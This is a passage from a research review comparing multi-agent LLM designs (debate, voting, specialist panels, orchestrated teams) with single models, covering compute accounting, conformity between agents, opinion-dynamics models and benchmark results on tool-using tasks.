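The positive study among the nine is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). It compares debate, voting, self-revision and mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several agents' answers and combines them into a new one. The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro and varied the number of parallel answers and successive steps. With comparable computation, debate led by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents by 2.7. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classed both results as undetermined because the compute figures came from a graph and did not match question by question.

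The benefit of debate also seems to depend on task difficulty and model strength. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, debate had only limited advantages over a single model that sampled or revised more. It did relatively better on harder problems and with weaker models, which leave more mistakes to correct.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger gain from a panel of medical specialists. An agent acting as the attending physician reads a patient's hospital notes, gives an initial opinion on each candidate diagnosis and recruits three specialists suited to the case. Each specialist votes to keep or reject each diagnosis, or abstains. If those who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their decision stands. If too many abstain, the physician's initial opinion stands. If the specialists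 disagree, the physician weighs their evidence.

The test covered 2,000 cases. The F1 score penalises both wrong and missed diagnoses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Tokens per case | F1 | All diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,908 | 78.7 | 44.3% |
| Ten-way self-consistency | 19,079 | 78.9 | 45.1% |
| Majority voting | 6,252 | 85.8 | 66.6% |
| Specialist panel | 15,458 | 87.5 | 67.1% |

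The panel beat self-consistency by 8.6 points with fewer tokens, but Lu and colleagues severely weakened that baseline by running every call at temperature zero. This removes most of the variation that self-consistency relies on, so ten samples did hardly better than one. Majority voting is a stronger baseline. Its prompt made agents decide on each diagnosis separately, as the panel did, and it came within 1.7 points of the panel with 40% of the tokens. Out of 2,000 cases, the panel got every diagnosis right in just 11 more than majority voting did.

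The panel's advantage varied with the model. It led the next-best method by more than five points with GPT-OSS-20B, but came third with Gemma-3-27B. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, Lu and colleagues compared the panel only with a single agent, and it raised F1 from 90.0 to 91.3. When they varied the panel's size on 200 cases, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then fell to between 67 and 68 with four to seven. These scores are far below those in the full test, so they are useful only for comparing panel sizes.

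A team of two agents may be enough when one can review the other's code. *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation* pairs an agent that writes scientific code with one that criticises it, both running on DeepSeek-V3. With equal computation, the pair outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. More complex teams did not perform significantly better than the pair.

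### How the unit of cost can change the winner

A method's cost depends on who pays for it and how, so *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) measured seven reasoning strategies by both queries and tokens, to cover people who buy access to a model and people who run their own. Monetary cost matters most when agents run on models with different prices, and elapsed time matters when a user is waiting.

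The table shows what a single model could do with the same amount of computation as the debate described earlier, which had five agents, three exchanges and 400-token answers. The figures exclude the question text and assume that reading a token takes a fifth as much computation as writing one.

| Matched on | Equally costly vote | Equally costly single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20 answers | 20 calls of any length |
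| Tokens written | 20 answers | 8,000 tokens |
| Money | 35 answers | 14,000 tokens |
| Tokens read and written | 95 answers | 38,000 tokens |
| Elapsed time, with parallel calls | No fixed limit | About 1,600 tokens |

Debate takes less elapsed time than one long chain of reasoning but more than a vote. Debaters can write at the same time within each round, so users wait for only four answers in a row, while a single agent writing 8,000 tokens would take about five times as long. A vote needs only one step, however many answers it collects, if there is enough hardware to run them together. Adding up the time of every call, instead of measuring the wait, removes the advantage of running calls in parallel.

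In Tran and Kiela's data, the sequential Gemini Flash team that scored 46.2% on FRAMES beats a single agent if the budget is measured in reported thinking tokens, but loses if it is measured in visible text. The team used 73 reported thinking tokens, while a single agent scored 33.3% with 89. The team also produced about 753 tokens of visible text, while a single agent scored 55.1% with only 363.

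Differences in how computation was measured may also help explain the conflicting results for mixture-of-agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* measured time per task and found the method 2.7 points ahead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted all tokens read and written and found it 7.2 points behind voting. Models read text much faster than they write it, so agents reading one another's answers adds less to a time-based measure than to a token count. However, the two experiments also used models of very different sizes, and neither tested the same model under both measures.

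Comparisons of dollar cost have mostly favoured single models so far. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took 105 comparisons with recorded prices from a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, and in 51 of them the baseline was both more accurate and cheaper than the team. Each baseline was the best of several, which gave it some advantage.

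## How agents in a debate come to agree

To learn how agents reach agreement, researchers record each agent's answer in every round and look at what changed. Comparing the debate's score with that of a vote shows only whether the exchange helped.

### Four kinds of transition

From one round to the next, an agent's answer can stay right, stay wrong, go from right to wrong or go from wrong to right. An answer that stays wrong may still change from one mistake to another. Average accuracy rises only if more answers go from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

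Suppose three agents answer ten questions and, after one exchange, all adopt the answer that most of them gave at first:

| Questions | Right answers before, of 3 | Right answers after, of 3 | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 right to right |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 right to right, 3 wrong to right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 right to wrong, 6 wrong to wrong |

The agents were unanimous on four of the ten questions before the exchange and on all ten afterwards. But the number of right answers stayed at 21 out of 30, and the majority was right on the same seven questions both times.

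The number of answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, also depends on how many were right at the start. If an agent starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then abandons 10% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, it loses eight right answers and gains six. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

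### Correct agents that give way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, built from different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The teams answered 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, exchanged answers twice and then voted, with five repeats. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 team-benchmark pairings, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. It raised accuracy for six of the ten teams on GSM8K.

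The paper stresses that debate can hurt even when stronger agents outnumber weaker ones. The best evidence is the team of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on each benchmark. A team of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, within the measurement error.

More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not make the agents noticeably better at keeping right answers.

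### Conformity, learning or a second attempt

An agent may change its answer simply because someone asked the question again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three conditions.

| What the agent saw | Agents changing their answer | Average accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
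|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Only its own answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Agents changed more than a third of their answers when they had nothing new to read. This rate is high partly because copies of the same model had already disagreed on these questions. Reading the others' reasoning raised individual accuracy, but the vote was no more accurate than after self-revision. The vote changed from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. Reading the others' reasoning also used 57% more tokens.

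Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity if an agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but adopts another agent's answer after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases. The agent changed from a wrong answer to the right one in 349 of these, from the right answer to a wrong one in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316.

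If agents were learning from arguments, reasoning should help them adopt right answers more than wrong ones. In 487 cases, agents changed their answer only when they could read the reasoning, with 146 corrections and 166 losses. These counts understate agents' judgement, because about half of the agents that held firmly to a wrong answer had no right answer to adopt. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that had the opportunity to switch and adjusted for how many others shared their first answer:

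| What the agent saw | Wrong agents adopting a right answer | Right agents adopting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

Agents favoured right answers, but reasoning made them more willing to adopt right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it did not make them better at telling the two apart.

The number of agents on each side had a much larger effect. In a test with constructed answers from four peers, agents were right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

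Telling agents to resist pressure can therefore prevent helpful revisions as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and prompted those agents to think independently. They made fewer changes from wrong answers to right ones, but also fewer from right to wrong, with no detectable gain in accuracy. *one axis no brake* explains that blocking only harmful revisions requires a signal that predicts whether the agent's answer is right. Across six model families, the models' own signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 64% to 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

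Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found that answers changed from wrong to right at least as often as from right to wrong in eight combinations of model and benchmark. But the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. The two studies also used different models and numbers of exchanges, so they don't show which kind of change is more common in general.

### Sycophancy between agents

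Sycophancy is excessive agreement, usually with a user. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for it between agents in five-round debates, which they ran in AutoGen with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They say a disagreement "collapses" if at least one agent starts with the right answer but not all agents finish with it.

On CommonsenseQA, 82% of such disagreements collapsed with two Qwen agents and 43% with three. If one of two agents gave way at random, the rate would be 50%. However, the measure also counts debates that end without agreement, including three-agent debates in which two agents are right and win the vote, so it is not an error rate.

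Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others. The ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that sycophancy caused agents to abandon those answers, because the researchers also told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of sycophancy more directly by changing the agents' instructions. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from an independent "troublemaker" to an agreeable "peacemaker". On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but accuracy across the 45 combinations ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%. Sycophancy did not prevent gains on MMLU-Pro, where all four three-agent line-ups beat the best single agent by 2.3 to 6.5 points. The study did not include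 a vote on the agents' first answers, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from sampling several answers rather than from debate.

Agents can also express agreement without changing their position. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents given no instruction about tone strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered, but few switched options. The switches came mainly from agents that strongly agreed with an objection to their own view. In two-agent debates, all of these agents switched when the team used one model or one model family, and 55% switched in mixed teams.

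Qian then secretly told one agent to oppose whatever it had just read. The agents receiving these objections changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed its earlier reasoning less strongly after an objection but mostly kept its answer. These newer models seem to change their answers much less readily than GPT-4o did on exam questions, though without correct answers we can't tell whether they were right to keep them.

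### Three models of opinion change

Researchers have borrowed mathematical models of human groups to describe these changes. In Morris DeGroot's model, from 1974, each agent moves part of the way towards the opinions it reads. If agent *i* reads one neighbour *j*, its belief *x* in an answer changes as follows:

*x*(*i*,*t*+1) = *x*(*i*,*t*) + *ε*[*x*(*j*,*t*) − *x*(*i*,*t*)].

With *ε* at 0.5, an agent with a belief of 0.3 moves to 0.6 after reading a neighbour with a belief of 0.9. Because every update is an average, no belief can leave the group's starting range. A connected group normally ends up sharing one belief.

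The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor to each agent's first opinion:

new belief = *λ* × (DeGroot's result) + (1−*λ*) × first belief.

With *λ* at 0.8, the same agent moves only to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Agents can then disagree permanently, but their beliefs stay within the range they started in.

Spin models, which physicists developed for magnets, treat opinions as discrete choices. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses one to explain how a slight bias can take over a group. With two options, let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone chooses the second option to +1 if everyone chooses the first. In a large group,

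*m*(*t*+1) = tanh[(*Jm*(*t*) + *h*)/*T*],

where *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is each agent's own bias and *T* is the amount of randomness. When *J*/*T* is above 1, conformity can turn even a tiny bias into near consensus. For example, let *J* be 1 and *h* 0.05. If *T* is 0.5, about 55% of agents choose the favoured option at first, and 98% do eventually. If *T* is 2, the share settles at about 52%. In Choi and colleagues' neutral model, by contrast, exchange does not favour either answer on average.

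Okawa had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommend stock portfolios over seven rounds, at different sampling temperatures. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the agents' initial lean towards American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, and the portfolios earned lower returns. At higher temperatures, this initial bias affected the group less. When panels of six GPT-3.5 agents judged pairs of responses, they similarly came to favour those written by GPT-3.5.

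The theory predicts a sharp threshold only for very large groups and a gradual change for teams of normal size. It also predicts that mixing different agents weakens the effect, which Okawa confirmed in controlled experiments. Raising the temperature is a less simple remedy than the equation suggests, because it makes both a language model's reasoning and its final choice more random.

### Hidden anchors and drifting beliefs

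Real agents' probabilities sometimes move outside the range that averaging allows. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent read one neighbour's answer and reported probabilities for the likely diseases. In many debates, an agent's confidence in the correct disease rose above every agent's starting value.

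Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor *b*, a belief that keeps pulling on the agent and may differ from its first answer:

*x*(*i*,*t*+1) = *x*(*i*,*t*) + *α*[*x*(*j*,*t*) − *x*(*i*,*t*)] + *β*[*b*(*i*) − *x*(*i*,*t*)].

If both agents are at 0.5, the anchor is at 0.9 and *β* is 0.3, the agent moves to 0.62, although no agent it has read was above 0.5.

A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit old data better, so it needs to be tested on new debates. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in belief changes in debates left out of the fitting, compared with about 5% for the older models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better on average than DeGroot's model, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Hidden anchors therefore seem to describe one of the three language models well, in tests on ten medical cases. The anchor term covers any change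 in belief that does not depend on the neighbour, so it may partly reflect the effect of answering a second time.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) ran 73,080 exchanges using eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each exchange, a model stated how strongly it believed a claim, read another agent's view and stated its belief again. The weight an agent gives its peer is its change in belief divided by the initial gap between their beliefs. If an agent at 0.4 reads a peer at 0.6 and moves to 0.7, the weight is 1.5. If it moves away to 0.3, the weight is −0.5. The models sometimes overshot their peers or moved away from them, which averaging can't explain because it allows only weights from 0 to 1.

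Exchanges also shifted the average belief. If each exchange raises the average by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 35 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. Dhayalkar applied the measured rules to simulated groups of 10,000 agents. How well the agents were connected explained almost none of the differences in the groups' final beliefs. Groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

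The title overstates this evidence, because the models are small and the agents exchange beliefs about a claim instead of working on a problem. In Choi and colleagues' reasoning debates, a central topology scored well below an all-to-all one.

### The first speaker's advantage

When agents speak in turn, the first answer can shape all the later ones. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) built teams from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They tested ten model pairings on four benchmarks, changing only whether the stronger agent spoke first or last.

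The comparison used questions on which the two models had given different answers when working alone and the team later chose one of those answers. The team chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy across all questions differed less, at 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

One question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, the stronger model correctly chose the shaft's diameter. When it spoke after two weaker agents that had chosen the key's thickness, it immediately adopted their answer. The correct answer never appeared in the debate, so a vote on the first-round answers could not have recovered it. When prompted to challenge others and resist changing its mind, the stronger agent kept the correct answer,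 and both weaker agents adopted it in the next round.

On average, this prompt raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the stronger agent spoke last. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well gave the stronger agent even more influence, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than when only the stronger agent was changed, so the weaker agents apparently had something useful to contribute. Having every agent write its first answer before reading the others would keep them from influencing each other at the start, but the experiment did not test this.

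### Long discussions and stopping rules

Xu and colleagues chose four rounds after a pilot with 50 GPQA questions. Accuracy and unanimous agreement both rose over the first rounds and had largely levelled off by the fourth. In their protocol, only the first speaker answers independently, so the first round already contains some exchange. This plateau therefore does not mean that a debate with independent first answers needs four exchanges.

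In longer discussions, agents can also drift away from the question, which Becker and colleagues call "problem drift" in a 2025 paper. In the failed algebra debate described earlier, for example, an agent was discussing a different polynomial by the third round. Repeating the original question in every prompt, as Yao and colleagues did, gives agents a chance to notice the drift. A rule based only on agreement won't detect drift if all the agents drift together.

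An agreement rule ends the debate once all agents, or a set share of them, give the same answer. A stability rule ends it once answers stop changing, even if agents still disagree. Either rule can end the debate on a wrong answer. A stability rule is better when agents rarely change their answers, since waiting for consensus could waste many rounds.

An agreement rule can save a lot of computation. Hao and colleagues held debates only on questions where the first answers differed, and used an average of 7,019 tokens per question. Debating every question would have used roughly 20,000 if the additional debates had been equally long.

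Under the same rule, agents don't correct mistakes they all share. The published averages imply that the five agents were right on about 85% of the questions where they agreed from the start. Their wrong answers on the other 15% account for nearly half of the first vote's errors. Another round might not have corrected many of these, because no agent had the right answer to share.

### When unanimity is evidence

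Unanimity is evidence of correctness to the extent that a team is more often unanimous when it is right than when it is wrong. Let *a* be the chance of unanimity when the team's most common answer is right, and *b* the chance when it is wrong. Then

odds that a unanimous answer is right = odds for any answer × *a*/*b*.

Agreement reached through debate can be weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent answers. Suppose a team is right 70% of the time, with or without debate. If its agents answer independently and are unanimous on 60% of the questions the team gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If debate raises these rates of unanimity to 95% and 80%, a unanimous answer is right 73% of the time, little more than the team's overall accuracy.

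Even independent answers can be misleading. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions covered facts, common sense, specialist knowledge and forecasts. None of the five methods they tried for combining the 125 answers, including majority voting and weighting by confidence, consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasts, every method performed close to chance.

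On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is an extreme case, because the exam excludes questions that leading models could answer, but it shows that agreement can be a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

Models can agree even when a question has no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models chose the same letter much more often than chance would predict, with agreement scores of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared tendencies like this can produce a majority when every model is guessing.

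The pattern of mistakes therefore matters more than the number of votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Agreement between models was more useful in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), on reasoning problems where different models made different mistakes. Using that agreement to choose among 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B beat a vote among those solutions on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points.

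## Experiments on tasks that need tools and many steps

An agent using tools to repair a large program has to find the faulty file before it can read it, and once it has edited the file, every later test runs on the edited version. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) defines such tasks by three properties: repeated interaction with an environment, information that is only partly visible at first, and a strategy that changes with feedback. Exam questions differ because each one contains everything an agent needs to answer it, and a mistake on one does not affect the next.

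These differences could favour either a single agent or several. Agents that search in different places can find information that a single agent would miss, so the information-theoretic argument for a single agent no longer applies. But voting is harder, because two correct repairs to a program rarely have the same text. Agents that act separately may also work from different facts, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

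### Five designs on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually broad comparison on tasks that need tools and many steps. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and a benchmark. The nine models are GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the tests on the last two benchmarks, and the published averages for those two include Gemini 3 Flash.

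The five designs are:

- **Single agent:** one model does all the work in a loop of up to ten steps.
- **Independent:** three agents work without contact, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds, with up to three steps per worker in each round.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds, with up to three steps per agent in each round.
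- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, which can also send one another some messages.

The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change with each kind of team. For example, +80.8% on the finance tasks means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The hybrid figure for BrowseComp-Plus is an estimate back-calculated from the overall mean.

| Benchmark | Tools | Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
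|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 50 | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 100 | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | about +6% |
| Workbench (office work) | 16 | 100 | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 7 | 20 | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 2 | 20 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |
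| PlanCraft (crafting in a game) | 4 | 100 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The 24 changes average −0.3%, but the 20 outside the finance benchmark average about −15%. Teams helped a great deal on finance and did badly on PlanCraft. On the other four benchmarks, the best team design scored within four points of a single agent.

Teams appear to have used more computation than single agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although the paper describes the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often overall (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The listed limits also allow three centralised workers a total of 45 steps and a single agent ten, although the paper says single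 agents received extra rounds to compensate. The gain on finance may therefore come partly from extra computation. A lack of computation is a less likely explanation for the teams' losses on PlanCraft, since they probably had more than single agents there too.

### A crafting task and a finance task

In PlanCraft, agents make objects in a simulation of the game Minecraft. A single agent asked to make a diorite wall finishes in three turns. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks onto the crafting grid, and crafts the wall.

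A centralised team assigns one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes a single call, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work is necessary, and messages about the other two jobs take up tokens that the team could have used for reasoning.

On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searches the news and then looks through company filings in little depth. It spends turns three to seven following up leads one at a time. In the team, one agent analyses news and regulation, another reads the filings and a third assesses the effect on the companies' operations. None needs another's results to start, and the orchestrator combines their findings at the end.

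These traces make the opposite results plausible, but Kim and colleagues examined them to explain results they already had. Their task complexity score is nearly the same for the two benchmarks (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft), even though they based it partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark.

### Team size and the number of turns

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Both models improved at first as agents were added. Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With Pro, the stronger model, the decentralised team peaked with fewer agents, and the centralised team gained less and less beyond five. The best number of agents therefore varied with both the model and the team's design, and two models from one company are too few to establish a general pattern.

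To describe the cost of coordination, they also fitted a formula for the number of reasoning turns *T* that a system of *n* agents takes:

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents because the exponent is above 1. The formula predicts 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten.

The relationship between team size and number of turns is based on only three team sizes. The standard designs contain one agent, three agents, or three agents and an orchestrator, so *n* is always 1, 3 or 4, and the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. The two designs with three agents averaged 11.4 turns (independent) and 26.1 (decentralised), so the way agents communicate can more than double the number of turns without any change in team size. The experimenters' settings also matter. Three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds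 would take 27 turns, close to the decentralised teams' average.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. This is hard to reconcile with their sweep, in which Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

The paper also measures coordination overhead in turns. Compared with a single agent, independent teams took 58% more turns, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. The paper sometimes treats these figures as multiples of the token budget, but turns vary in length from a one-line message to a long analysis.

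### Does a team help only below 45%?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 19 predictors of success to all 260 configurations. It explains 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting. According to Kim and Liu, the earlier version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported 51%.

The number of agents has no significant effect by itself. Its coefficient is 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The paper's best-known rule comes from an interaction between the number of agents and the success rate of a single agent. If *A* is the logarithm of team size and *P* is the single agent's success rate, both on standardised scales, the terms involving *A* are

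(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × *A*.

Adding agents stops helping when the bracket reaches zero, at *P* = 0.17. The paper converts this to a success rate of about 45% and recommends teams only for tasks on which a single agent scores below that.

That threshold is much less certain than it sounds. It comes from dividing a coefficient that could easily be zero by the interaction coefficient, for which the evidence weakens under the paper's own stricter tests. The interaction's *p*-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, and to 0.084 after a correction for testing many predictors. The conversion is also puzzling, because a standardised value of 0.17 should lie slightly above the average, but single agents averaged 46.6%.

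Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor under both tests. But its coefficient is positive, which means only that systems in general do better on tasks where single agents do better, not that teams stop helping on those tasks.

They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it predicted the right direction in 15. Each result comes from 20 tasks, so one task changes the score by five points, and the typical margin of error is 20 points either way. The check also compares the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours the teams. The best team beat the single agent in all nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, but in three of them it won by only one task. In three of the nine, the four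 teams' average score was lower than the single agent's.

#### Other claims from the same study

The regression reportedly picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would do best on BrowseComp-Plus. The best teams still beat the single agents on that benchmark, by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model.

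Kim and Liu report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. The independent teams' poor results are not evidence against majority voting, because nothing in that design compares the agents' answers.

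The evidence that coordination does the most harm on tool-heavy tasks is weak too. Workbench has the most tools (16), and its best team gained 5.6%, while centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has only two tools. The claim is based on a negative interaction between the number of tools and efficiency (success relative to the number of turns). Single agents are the most efficient, so the negative sign, taken alone, suggests that they do relatively worse as tools are added. The interaction is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities within benchmarks (*p* = 0.205).

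### Testing the rule on customer service

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) applied the 45% rule to a new setting, customer service, and published their plan in advance. A simulated customer contacts an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and the agent must follow company policy while looking up and changing records. In the team version, an orchestrator talks to the customer, a second agent handles the database and a third advises on policy.

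Thirteen combinations of model and company passed the basic checks for a working team. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In two of the combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When the team's token limit was removed, it still trailed by 10 points in one of these two combinations. The gap disappeared in the other, but the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

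However, the team had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the tool definitions, and the database agent exactly followed only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. A repair raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment. About three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The results show that a weak single agent is not enough reason to expect a gain from using a team, though a better-built team might have lost by less.

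Yang and Shi also identify a statistical trap in rules of this kind. A lucky run by the single agent raises its score and, at the same time, shrinks the team's apparent gain. Let *β* be the true change in the gain as the single agent's ability rises, and *λ* the share of variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. Plotting the gain against the score then gives a slope of

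*λβ* − (1 − *λ*).

If *λ* were 0.8, the slope would be −0.2 even with no real relationship. To avoid this, they predicted each gain from the same model's scores with the other two companies. The slope was −0.41, but the interval was −1.51 to 0.68, so the experiment could not establish whether teams help less as models improve.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design their own teams with a five-way vote. The vote generally did better, including on web research and software repairs, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved considerably.

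For office software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) pairs a planner with an agent that carries out the plan. With weaker models, the pair did modestly better than a single agent, perhaps because the planner explored the system before acting, but the single agent was consistently better value. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven workflows on ten benchmarks and finds gains on some tasks and losses on others. Despite its title, it does not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

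### Mixed teams and small models

A team can also combine strong and weak models, perhaps to save money. Kim and colleagues tried 13 such mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven centralised mixtures scored lower than a team made entirely of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers scored 17%, which was 20 points lower. The six decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher on average, a difference that could be chance with 100 tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute most of it to the stronger members.

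The results for Anthropic's models are unclear because the paper gives two different baselines. A weak Claude orchestrator with strong Claude workers scored 42%. The paper reports the all-strong team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another, so the mixed team scored either one percentage point lower or ten points higher.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of small models can replace a larger one. They compared single agents with a team in which an orchestrator directs a web searcher, a coder and a file reader, all running on Qwen3-8B. The single agents had the same kinds of tools. The table gives results with extended reasoning switched on for the single agents and, in the team, only for the orchestrator. The AIME column combines the 2024 and 2025 sets.

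| System | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 8B | 21.8% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 13.0% | 24.8 |
| Team, 8B | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 14.0% | 8.5 |
| Single agent, 32B | 23.0% | 45.0% | 60.1% | 15.0% | 34.3 |

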